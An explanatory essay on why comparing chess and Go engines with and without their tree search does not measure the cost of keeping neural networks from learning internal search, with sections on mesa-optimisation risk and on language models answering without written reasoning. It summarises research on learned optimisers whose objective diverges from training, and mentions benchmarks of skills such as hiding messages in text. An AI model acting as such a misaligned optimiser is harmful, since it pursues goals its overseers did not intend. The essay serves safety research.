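# Why removing external search does not measure the cost of suppressing search learned inside a neural network

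## External search, internal search and the cost in question

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, along with a forecast of the game's result. The search program, which people wrote by hand, calls the network hundreds of times before each move to explore possible continuations. The design comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself.

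The two parts come apart easily. Anyone can leave the search program off, give the network the position once and play the move with the highest probability. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered both versions in a tournament among chess programs. With 400 rounds of search per move, Leela reached a rating of 2858 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. From the network alone it reached 2292. A gap of 566 points gives the full engine an expected score of about 96% against its own network, so the program earns its keep. But 2292 is still strong play, and the bare network also solved 88.6% of 10,000 chess puzzles in a test that required every move of the solution. (The gap deserves more trust than the absolute figures. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point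 out that one and the same chess agent rates 2895 against humans online and 2299 in an engine tournament.)

The 566 points measure the playing strength lost by leaving off the external search program, not the strength lost by playing without any search. Leaving it off changed none of the network's weights, so the network may still compare continuations inside its layers before it outputs any probabilities. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found signs of something close to this in a Leela network, whose choice of move depends in some positions on internal representations of later moves.

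Some AI safety proposals would keep networks from learning to search or plan inside their weights. Whether these proposals are worth adopting depends partly on how much performance they would give up, and an experiment that leaves the network's internals unchanged does not measure that loss.

### One pass and many

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called internal values, or activations. The Leela chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A forward pass has no loops, so a dead-drawn ending gets the same amount of computation as a position with a forced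 mate in five. The network has two outputs: a policy head, which gives the move probabilities, and a value head, which forecasts a win, draw or loss. A policy network turns a situation into a probability for each possible action.

A single pass runs through fifteen consecutive layers, so the network could do some comparing of alternatives before it produces a move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out a move after every layer by sending the values at that point straight to the policy head. They played these truncated versions against each other and obtained ratings of 609 after the first layer, 1082 after the eleventh, 1670 after the fourteenth and 2268 after the fifteenth. The low early ratings probably understate what the early layers contain, since training never required those layers to produce a readable move.

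Ruoss and colleagues describe the network they tested, T82, as convolutional, an older design that scans the board with local filters, but they wrote before the Leela project had published its architecture. Sandmann and colleagues describe a T82 network with the same depth and width. They identify it as a transformer, the design used in language models, and rated it within 24 points of the 2024 entry. The two are very likely the same network, in which case the rating of 2292 and the evidence of look-ahead both apply to it.

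The external program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In each round, the program follows a path down the tree, favouring moves that the policy head rates highly, moves that have turned out well so far and moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the forecast to update the moves that led there. After a set number of rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper on AlphaZero, explains that the program makes up for examining far fewer positions than a conventional engine by using the network to focus on the most promising variations.

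The same search also supplies the training data. The engine and network play games against themselves, and training adjusts the policy head to predict how the search distributed its visits in each position. The value head learns to predict the final result. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained the latest Leela design on games played at 600 positions per move. Training therefore pushes the network to reproduce in one pass what a search concluded after several hundred passes. The network could do this by storing many good rules of thumb, by running some abbreviated search of its own, or by a mixture of the two, and the strength of its moves does not show which.

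### What counts as search

External search means a hand-written program that calls a network many times to compare possible continuations. Monte Carlo tree search is the standard example. The definition also covers search one move deep, which papers on chess often don't count as search. Ruoss and colleagues, for example, tested Leela's value head alone by evaluating the position after each legal move and playing the move that scored best. They list the resulting rating of 2418 as play without search, though this method makes some twenty to thirty network calls per move. The 2292 rating comes from a single call.

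Internal search is a learned computation inside the network's layers that compares possible continuations before the network produces an output. Look-ahead is weaker, in that the network uses information about future moves or states to choose its present action, without necessarily weighing one future against another. A learned heuristic maps a situation directly to an action and compares no continuations at run time. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, which a network could favour purely because of its shape on the board.

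In a position where a rook sacrifice forces mate two moves later, three kinds of network could play the sacrifice for different reasons. A network using a heuristic might favor it because sacrifices usually work against an exposed king beside an open file. A network with look-ahead represents the mating move somewhere in its middle layers, and that representation raises the probability of the sacrifice. A network with internal search also represents a quiet alternative and what follows from it, and its output depends on how the two lines compare. The evidence on Leela is strongest for look-ahead, though *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs that the network considers several move sequences. The boundaries between these categories can be blurry in practice, so an experiment has to fix them before it starts.

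Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer. It counts here as neither external nor internal search, because the network outputs the text and then receives it as input. Forbidding it does not change what happens within a single pass through the network.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, sets out a related distinction that runs through much of the AI safety literature. Direct optimisation computes a new answer for each situation s by scoring the available actions with some function U(s, a) and taking the highest, as tree search does. Amortised optimisation does most of the work beforehand. A developer collects many situations paired with good solutions, fits a function f that maps one to the other, and answers each new situation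 with a single evaluation of f. It is called amortised because the work of collecting the data and fitting f is spread over all later uses.

The difference is clearest with unlimited computing power, where a direct optimiser finds the best action but an amortised one only converges on the best guess at what the solutions in its dataset would look like. A tree search with the rules of chess and enough time needs no example games, while an amortised player has to be trained on millions. Leela uses both, with an amortised network guiding a direct search. Ruoss and colleagues call play from the network alone "amortized planning".

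That label describes how the network came by its answers but doesn't specify what the fitted function does when it runs. If a small direct optimisation is the most efficient way to match the solutions in the dataset, fitting may well find a function that performs one. The Conjecture post guesses in a postscript, with stated uncertainty, that current networks are poorly suited to this because a pass of fixed length has no loops and no support for branching. However, a fixed number of layers does leave room for a fixed number of search steps. Ruoss and colleagues themselves remark that transformers may learn to unroll iterative computation across their layers.

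### Optimisers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through possible weights. The paper introduced the best-known term for a trained network that is also an optimiser, "mesa-optimiser".

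*Risks from Learned Optimization* warns that a mesa-optimiser's objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. In its example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and may acquire the objective of reaching red things instead. In a maze with blue doors, it would then travel competently to the wrong place. This mismatch could not arise if networks never became optimisers, which is the appeal of keeping search out of them.

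Internal search, as defined above, is a slightly weaker condition than mesa-optimisation because it does not require an objective identifiable as a separate part of the network. Both terms describe a system's internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. They also concede that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists and that it would be hard to establish whether a given model is one. A proposal to build networks without internal search faces the same difficulty, because somebody has to confirm that the search is gone.

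When should training produce such a thing? The 2019 paper's main argument concerns where the work happens. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and that training can apply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can spend all of P on tuning responses in advance, which comes to P/N per situation. Or it can spend part of it, f(x), on building a network that performs x bits of optimisation itself whenever it runs. Each situation then receives

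(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. The tuning term shrinks as N grows; the run-time term stays the same size. In a diverse environment run-time search therefore wins.

The formula also gives the cost of forbidding run-time optimisation, though Hubinger and colleagues do not derive it. Under the ban, x is 0 and each situation gets P/N. If f(0) is 0, the loss is x − f(x)/N, taken at the best x. For illustration, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². With two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, and the ban reduces the total from 50.5 bits to 50, a loss of about one per cent. With twenty kinds, the best x is 10, and the ban halves the total from 10 bits to 5. The model assumes that f does not depend on N, which Hubinger and colleagues say holds only roughly. A good search usually needs knowledge of the problem it searches, and supplying that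 knowledge for twenty problems takes more training than for two. Still, the model gives a reason to expect that no single figure for the cost will apply both to chess and to everything else.

Other conditions in the paper also make learned search more likely. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and a search procedure can be very compact. A full list of turns through a long maze takes more space than a short program that solves any maze, so pressure for brevity could produce a maze-solver even from training on one maze. Memory also helps, because a network that can store intermediate results and return to them, as a recurrent network does from one time step to the next, has more time to finish a long computation. The paper calls the opposing factor reachability. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly built search algorithm may not improve performance at all,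 which would make search hard to learn.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network could play chess well, within reasonable limits on computation, only by learning something like tree search internally. Networks have since learned to play strongly with a single forward pass, and the newest Leela design reaches 2374 in tests by Monroe and colleagues. Either training has produced internal search, or large collections of heuristics can play better than Hubinger and colleagues expected.

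### Proposals that act on the weights

The same paper contains most of the ideas for discouraging learned search, and each removes one reason for a network to learn it. Developers can supply the search as fixed code and use training only for what the code needs, such as an objective or an evaluation. The stronger the search in the code, the less a network gains from learning its own. This is a claim about incentives, and only experiments can show whether it holds in trained systems. Leela already has a strong search in code, but researchers still found signs of look-ahead in its network.

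Developers can also penalise long computations at run time, which favours heuristics worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues expect this penalty to disfavour mesa-optimisers and a penalty on description length to favour them, because a search procedure is short to write down but slow to run. They also offer a speculative conjecture that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem cannot be a mesa-optimiser. A circuit needs separate hardware for every step, so a small circuit does little computation, whatever the length of the shortest program for the same task.

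Limiting memory prevents a system from caching partial results. Restricting each system to a narrow task lowers N in the formula above, but requires many systems.

Supplying the search as code leaves an external search in place. A penalty on running time or a limit on memory can apply to a network that works alone or to one inside a larger engine, and the cost of suppressing internal search may differ between the two.

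### Four cells

V(E,I) is the performance of a system. E is 1 if an external search program is running and 0 if not. I is 1 for a network with whatever internal search unconstrained training has given it, and 0 for a network with none. This gives four cells, shown here with Leela's ratings from the 2024 tournament in the cells they apply to.

| | Unconstrained network (I = 1) | Network without internal search (I = 0) |
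|---|---|---|
| External search on (E = 1) | V(1,1): 2858 | V(1,0): no trustworthy measurement |
| External search off (E = 0) | V(0,1): 2292 | V(0,0): no trustworthy measurement |

The usual comparison, between the engine and the bare network, reads down the left-hand column of the table and gives V(1,1) − V(0,1), which is 566 points. The effect of removing internal search is instead a difference across a row. It is V(0,1) − V(0,0) for a network that works alone and V(1,1) − V(1,0) for one that keeps an external search. From here on, "capability cost" means a difference of this second kind, the performance a network loses by lacking internal search, compared with an unconstrained network with the same stated resources, such as size, training data and computation per move.

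The values in the left column do not constrain those in the right. If V(0,0) were 2250, internal search would be worth only 42 points to the bare network. If it were 1400, internal search would be worth 892, more than the tree search adds. Both values fit the tournament results equally well. Unconstrained training may also have given Leela no internal search at all, in which case the two columns are identical and the cost is zero.

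Nor can one of the two costs stand in for the other. They differ by

[V(1,1) − V(0,1)] − [V(1,0) − V(0,0)]

which is the amount by which external search helps the unconstrained network more than it helps the constrained one. If a tree search mostly redoes what the layers would have done, it helps the constrained network more, and the cost is smaller for a full engine than for a bare network. If the tree search depends on a network that already foresees the critical lines, the cost could be larger. Monroe and colleagues offer a rough parallel, for network quality in general. Their new network beats an older Leela network of about the same size by 278 points when each plays from a single pass. Inside the full engine the advantage is a little over 100. That fits the idea that search covers for a weaker network, but the AlphaZero paper warns that frequent draws at the top compress the Elo scale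 in chess, and some of the shrinkage may come from there.

The right-hand column stays empty because filling it requires a network that has been shown to contain no internal search and was trained as well as the unconstrained network. Playing strength cannot show that a network has no internal search, since a heuristic and a search can pick the same move. Cutting the suspected parts out of a finished network does not give V(0,0) either, because a network trained under the constraint from the start could have used those layers for something else and might play considerably better than the damaged one. The 2019 model assumes this kind of reuse when it returns f(x) to ordinary tuning.

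## Game players tested with and without a search program

AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor of AlphaZero, learned Go in 2017 from self-play alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rated the finished program against several older ones, giving every player five seconds a move. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 with its tree search. The raw network, which processed each position once and played its most probable move, reached 3,055.

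Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. Nobody can check that by playing the games, since a gap this large has to be estimated through a chain of opponents of intermediate strength. The order of the players is more informative. The raw network rated 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and AlphaGo Fan ran a tree search on 176 graphics processors. The 2017 network, using a single pass, therefore played nearly as well as two networks with a large search had played two years earlier.

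Leela's gap of 566 points is about a quarter of AlphaGo Zero's, but Leela ran only 400 rounds of search per move. A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 rounds in about 0.4 seconds, so the full program probably ran 10,000 or more in five seconds. Draws also compress ratings at the top in chess. The two gaps therefore don't show that Go rewards search four times as much as chess does.

The 2024 tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues is still the cleanest source for chess, because the full Leela engine and its network without search played the same opponents. Monroe and colleagues tested a newer Leela network in two events. In the first, no player used tree search, and each pair played 200 games. Some players chose the policy head's top move, and others used the value head to search one move ahead.

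| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved | Billion operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Leela network, top policy move | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| New Leela network, one-move search | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Older Leela network, top policy move | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Older Leela network, one-move search | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Ruoss network, 9 million parameters, one-move search | 2044 | 86.2% | 14.2 |
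| Ruoss network, 136 million parameters, one-move search | 2257 | 92.7% | 215 |
| Ruoss network, 270 million parameters, one-move search | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |

One move of search added 92 points to the new network and 72 to the older one, with a margin of error of about 40 points on each rating. (The comparison also swaps the policy head for the value head, so not all of the gain need come from looking one move ahead.)

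In the second event, both Leela networks played inside the full engine, with 2,000 games at each of three time limits. The older network could run roughly 160,000 rounds of search per game at the shortest limit and 640,000 at the longest. The new network led by 112 points at the shortest limit and 105 at the longest, and the number of draws rose from 931 to 1,031. Neither event included a match between the full engine and its own bare network, so these results can't be combined to calculate how much the search adds.

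Leela and AlphaGo Zero both train their networks on the output of a search. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested search on networks trained without it. They trained small networks for 17 games with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that shifts a policy towards moves that led to good results. Then they froze the networks and combined them with new tree-search programs written by a language model. Search made the trained policies substantially stronger in most of the board games, but in chess the combination stalled and kept drawing by repetition.

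The gain from search depended on the knowledge guiding it. Li and colleagues also had the language model write evaluation rules for each game, and search guided by those rules beat search guided by the small networks in nearly every game. Only the rule-guided version scored at all against dedicated engines, and in chess it scored at most 7% against their weakest settings. They conclude that search improves whatever knowledge of the game is available but can't replace missing knowledge.

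*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) has the simplest design, testing one network at the card game Legends of Code and Magic against a single opponent, the champion program ByteRL. With a search program and no knowledge of the opponent's deck, the network won 51.35% of 10,000 games. Without search, playing its own top choice, it won 26.8%. By the Elo formula, that is a difference of about 185 points against this one opponent.

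### Ratings from different fields of opponents

An Elo rating summarises results against a particular set of opponents. The largest network from Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 against humans, in fast games on the website Lichess, and 2299 among chess programs. Changing the opponents moved its rating by 596 points, which is more than Leela's rating fell in 2024 when its search was removed.

Miłosz and colleagues therefore call such networks master strength and avoid the word "grandmaster". They note that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits.

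Subtracting published ratings can easily mislead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites 3444 for the full Leela engine, from a rating list for chess programs, and 2895 for the Ruoss network on Lichess. The paper doesn't subtract one from the other. Doing so would value search at 549 points, which is close to the 566 from the 2024 tournament only by coincidence. The ratings belong to different networks, and one was earned against programs and the other against people. Using the Ruoss network's tournament rating of 2299 instead would give 1,145 points.

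A comparison of play with and without search is therefore useful only when both versions faced the same opponents, as they did in the Go tournament, the 2024 chess tournament and the card game. Even then, ratings can differ from head-to-head results. One of the networks that Miłosz and colleagues trained was rated level with its parent across a whole field of opponents but scored 53% against it in 1,000 direct games.

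### What the difference measures

As with Leela, both versions of AlphaGo Zero used the same weights, so the 2,130 points measure how much extra computation at run time helped a network that may already have been searching inside its layers.

Switching off a player's search program removes only the comparing of continuations that happens outside the network, so the difference in play understates the total value of search by whatever the network's internal search contributes. If the network's own layers already detect the reply that refutes a tempting capture, a tree search that finds the same refutation adds nothing, and the position is counted as one that needed no search. The better the internal search, the more positions are counted this way. A network with perfect internal search would gain nothing from a search program, and the comparison would put the value of search at zero even in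 a game that search decides.

The size of the gap gives no hint of how large this error is, because pure pattern knowledge shrinks the gap in the same way. A network that has memorised the right move also leaves the program nothing to add. Li and colleagues ran into a version of this when they wanted to compare search programs across games, since a strong starting policy makes every search look feeble. They scored each program by the share of the remaining room for improvement that it filled:

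improvement = (F_search − F_policy) / (U_max − F_policy)

Here F_search is the average result with search, F_policy is the result of the policy alone, and U_max is the best result the game allows. The denominator also includes a tiny constant, and the score is capped at 1 and −1. A search program that lifts a policy from 0.2 to 0.6 in a game with a maximum of 1 achieves half the possible improvement. One that lifts a better policy from 0.8 to 0.9 also achieves half, with a quarter of the raw gain. The formula adjusts for how much improvement is possible, but it doesn't show why the second policy started at 0.8.

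### Networks trained to assist a search

Other features of the comparison have the opposite effect, making the search program look more valuable than it is. One is that the network was trained to assist the search. In AlphaGo Zero's tree search, each round picks the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move and U is proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the probability from the network's policy head, and N is the number of earlier visits to the move. The policy head's task is to keep good moves under consideration. A move that it ranks second still gets plenty of visits, and the search determines the final order.

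Without search, the network plays the move it ranks first, so it gets no credit for ranking the right move second. Suppose the search that set its training target gave 45% of its visits to a winning move and 40% to a sound alternative. A network that learns 41% and 44% has matched the target closely, and the error will barely weaken the full engine, since the search will look at both moves. Without the search, the network plays the wrong one. This happens often in practice. Miłosz and colleagues tested the newest Leela network on 100,000 puzzles, and in 71% of the positions where it chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice.

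They trace the problem to two mismatches. First, visit counts are only a rough guide to which move gives the best winning chances in play without search, because the search keeps visiting plausible alternatives. Second, the training positions come from games that a network played with search. Without search, the network makes mistakes the engine would not make and reaches positions it has rarely seen.

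Developers also choose designs by how well the full engine plays. Silver and colleagues found that merging AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks into one made the network slightly less accurate at predicting professional players' moves, but raised the program's strength with search by about 600 points. Predicting professionals' moves is a poor measure of strength, so this doesn't prove that the merged network played worse alone. But the developers chose to merge the networks because it helped the search.

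Miłosz and colleagues tried to find out how much strength the bare network loses through such mismatches. They took the released Leela network, rated 2374, and continued its training for 2,000 steps of self-play with no tree search at any point. The only reward was the result of the game, estimated after each move by the value head. Plain self-play of this kind tends to collapse onto a few favourite moves, so their preferred version adds a penalty,

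Σ π_old(a) · log(π_old(a) / π_new(a))

summed over the legal moves a, where π_old gives the probabilities of the original network and π_new those of the network in training. If the new network drops a move that the original thought promising, the logarithm for that move becomes very large, so the network keeps such moves alive until game results settle the matter.

Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on forced mates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength hardly changed. The best-rated version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 rating points and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues note that this was the best of many configurations, which makes its result look better than it is.

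A correction of 10 or 20 points is small next to a gap of several hundred, which somewhat eases the worry that the bare network is poorly tuned for playing alone. The worry remains because the retraining was short and gentle, and its penalty kept the network close to its original behavior. The retraining fixed near misses. It corrected about 41% of the positions in which the original network had given the right move more than a 30% chance, but none of the 390 in which it had given that move less than a 5% chance. A network trained from the start to play alone might differ from Leela by much more. The 17 points are best treated as a lower bound on this bias, and no upper bound is known.

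As a control in the same study, Miłosz and colleagues trained the original network for the same 2,000 steps directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on unseen puzzles rose to 96.8%, a gain about three times the largest from self-play, but it lost 258 rating points and 730 of 1,000 games against the network it started from. They attribute this to puzzle training improving single moves in positions the network rarely reaches in its own play. A constrained network could likewise keep its puzzle accuracy after losing much of its strength, so experiments that measure a capability cost need whole games as well as puzzles.

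A network playing without search also needs a rule for choosing a move from its probabilities. The Go and chess comparisons above used the most probable move. Miłosz and colleagues ran an extra tournament in which every network drew its moves at random, in proportion to its probabilities. Sharpening the original network's distribution in positions where the value head predicted the result with little uncertainty added 361 points with no change to the weights. A distribution fitted to visit counts is broad because the search spreads its visits across moves, and random draws from it fail to win games that the top move would have won. A rating for a network without search therefore needs a note on how it chose its moves.

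### Search in the training data

The network without its search program is itself largely a product of search. AlphaGo Zero and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* use the same rule, in which training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's forecast v with the game's result z. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π, which are usually based on the visit counts. The last keeps the weights θ from growing too large. No term rewards the network for winning games without search.

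*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes how search and training improve the network in a cycle. A search can change the network's initial choice of move, for instance when a promising move runs into a strong reply. Training then updates the weights to reflect the correction, so the next search starts from a better initial choice. How much the network learns depends on the quality of the search, and it learns little from searches that use little compute and mostly repeat its own choice.

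So the comparison removes search during play but keeps all the search that went into training. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that students had virtually identical strength whether their training games were generated by convolutional networks or by transformers. They infer that the strength of the teacher, the network behind the training searches, matters far more than its architecture.

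Other searchless chess players have similar teachers. The Ruoss network learned from move evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches millions of positions per second. Miłosz and colleagues say that every network in this line of work imitates a stronger and slower player.

As a result, the ratings of 2,292 in chess and 3,055 in Go are too high to represent a player built without any search, and a gap calculated from them understates how much search contributed over the whole project. A network trained on visit counts is the right baseline for a developer who wants fixed search code around a constrained network and trains that network on the code's conclusions, but a developer who wants no search anywhere would need a different one.

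The PPO networks of Li and colleagues come closer to that second baseline, but they were weak. Even before any search was added, the rules written by the language model were better guides than these networks. The networks were deliberately small, though, so their weakness doesn't show how strong a large network could become without learning from search. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two training methods for board games using networks closer in size. Gumbel AlphaZero learns from its own searches, while KLENT optimises the policy directly. When the same search program was added at play time, networks trained with KLENT kept getting stronger as the number of simulations rose, so a network can benefit from search without having been trained with it.

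### The computation that goes with the search

Switching off a search program also removes nearly all of the player's computation. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization* reports that search time grows in proportion to the number of simulations, because each one calls the network again. In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and had one minute per move, enough for nearly five million positions. Without search, its network would have evaluated only one. The difference in strength between the player with search and the player without it therefore reflects both the benefit of comparing continuations and the benefit of doing far more computation.

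To separate the benefit of search from the benefit of extra computation, somebody would have to spend the same computation another way, for example on a much larger network that still plays in one pass. Nobody seems to have built one on that scale, but the three sizes of the Ruoss network allow a rough guess. From the smallest to the largest, computation per move rises thirtyfold and the rating rises by 255 points, or about 50 points per doubling. The last doubling added 42 points. Leela's 400 rounds of search amount to between eight and nine doublings of computation. If each doubling were worth 42 to 52 points, a single-pass network with the same budget would gain about 360 to 450 points, compared with the 566 that the search program added.

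This extrapolation goes far beyond the measured range, and the gains would probably fade well before the eighth doubling. I would not rely on the exact figures, but they suggest that a good part of the 566 points could come from extra computation of any kind. Playing strength depends on more than computation, though, since the new Leela network beat the largest Ruoss network with about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move, thanks to a better design and a different kind of training data.

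One-move search multiplied the new Leela network's computation by 20 and added 92 points. That is about 21 points per doubling of computation, less than half of what the Ruoss networks gained per doubling from being made larger.

Researchers who compare search methods already control for search time. Li and colleagues gave every program 50 milliseconds per decision, and *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization* treats equal search time as the fair condition. This standard is hard to apply to a network without search, which makes one pass and cannot use the remaining time. The measured gap between play with search and play without it therefore depends on the search budget. In the card game, widening the search from 12 candidate plans to 96 kept adding strength, so the gap of 24.6 percentage points could have been larger or smaller at another setting.

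### What a large gain establishes

Even after these corrections, the comparison shows whether a task rewards search. If a search program adds hundreds of points to a strong network, working through continuations at run time finds better moves than the network's first answer. The gap in Go is 2,130 points, too large for any plausible adjustment for tuning to change that conclusion. This matters for safety proposals because training on a task that rewards search favors learning some search inside the network, if the network has room for it.

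If Leela's layers already searched as well as the external program, adding that program would improve play only a little. The large gain therefore also means that any search the layers perform falls well short of 400 rounds of tree search.

Results on forced mates suggest the same conclusion. Miłosz and colleagues tested the newest Leela network, before retraining it, on mates of increasing length. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. Part of the decline occurs because a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right, and a mate in five becomes a mate in four after the first move. Dividing each success rate by the rate for mates one move shorter gives a rough success rate for the first move alone, assuming that the later positions are about as hard as the shorter puzzles in the set. This rate is 94% for a mate in three, 83% for a mate in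 four and 75% for a mate in five. The network's first answer gets less reliable as the calculation gets longer, and long calculations are where a search program can help most.

These tests do not measure how much a network would lose if its internal search were removed. A tree search applies the exact rules of the game, stores every position it visits and runs hundreds of passes in sequence, while a fifteen-layer network lacks most of these abilities.

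Small gains from search are much harder to interpret. In the card game Hearts, Li and colleagues found that search gave no systematic advantage over the rules that guided it. Hearts may reward search very little, or the search program may have been a bad one for the game, since it has to guess the hidden cards before it can calculate. The method of guessing affected their results in poker, where they measured exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent could win from a player, so lower is better. In a simplified form of poker called Leduc, the search program with its learned evaluation rules scored 0.91. When they replaced its default way of guessing the hidden cards with a more elaborate one that the language model had written, exploitability rose to 1.21.

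## Language models tested without written reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a forward pass for each. It has no separate search program to switch off, but it can work through a problem by writing intermediate steps before it answers. Experimenters can forbid those steps and require an immediate answer. Comparing the two conditions resembles testing Leela with and without its tree search, because both experiments test the same weights with and without a procedure that links many forward passes.

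Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy math competition problems. The model solved 45% of them when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it had 12,000 tokens for written reasoning.

Leela's search program is fixed code that would run the same way around a network with no internal search. In a language model's written reasoning, by contrast, the weights that produce the answer also determine which step the model writes next, whether it detects a dead end, and when it stops. Constraining what those weights compute within a pass could therefore damage the written reasoning too.

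### Search in code, in text and in layers

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of search built on the same model, MAV. MAV has 2.7 billion parameters and learned chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant from games written as text. In the external search, a tree search program repeatedly calls MAV to suggest moves, evaluate them and work out the position that follows each one, so the program needs no game engine.

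Schultz and colleagues trained MAV to write out a search tree as text, which they call internal search. For the training data, they built small trees from positions that game engines had scored and converted each tree into a line of text. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each point (two to five) and how many moves ahead to look (one to three). In one of their chess examples, MAV first rated a wrong move highest, then found the only winning move after writing out a tree three moves wide and one deep.

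"Internal" here means inside a single call to the model. One call includes a forward pass for every token of the tree, so a tree written out this way is written reasoning. Search can happen in three places.

| Where the search happens | What holds the alternatives | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Outside code | The program's memory | Don't run the program |
| Text | The tokens written so far | Demand an immediate answer |
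| Layers | Internal values during a pass | No established method |

Each study needs to be checked for whether the model compares moves in its written output or only inside its layers. Even without a search tree, MAV can list the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each before naming the best one. That list compares moves one step deep in text, so a study that used it as the baseline "without search" would still include some search.

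### How long a task a model can do without writing

Ward, Gould and Woodruff (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured what language models can do when they answer directly. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and skills that matter for safety, such as hiding messages in text. They stopped the models from reasoning first by writing prompts for each benchmark and restricting the output format. Many questions allowed only a one-token answer.

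They expressed difficulty as the average time a person needs to solve a question with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with human times, and for others Ward and colleagues ran small trials. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of real ones. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time, which amounts to

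p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of solving a question that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon.

For GPT-5.5, the horizon is about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning allowed. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from reasoning in text.

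As a second measure of difficulty, they had an older model, o3-mini, attempt each question eight times with written reasoning and counted the tokens in its shortest successful attempt. Answering immediately, GPT-5.5 was right half of the time on questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. GPT-5.5 can evidently do some work without writing that o3-mini has to write down. The token count doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 performs the same steps in its layers, knows a shortcut, or remembers the answer.

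Ward and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound on reasoning without text, since models that have learned to reason in writing may do badly when they must answer immediately, and better prompts could raise their scores. Recall, however, raises the figures, because some of the benchmarks ask for facts, and a model that remembers a fact gets credit for the minutes a person would have spent working it out. The doubling time barely changed when Ward and colleagues kept only the questions with measured human times, so Claude Opus 4.7's guesses for the other questions are probably not producing the trend.

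### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

The same group repeated the test on 7 September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of 37 benchmarks. Its fitted horizon for questions with short answers was two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit because too few of the questions were hard enough to show where the model starts to fail.

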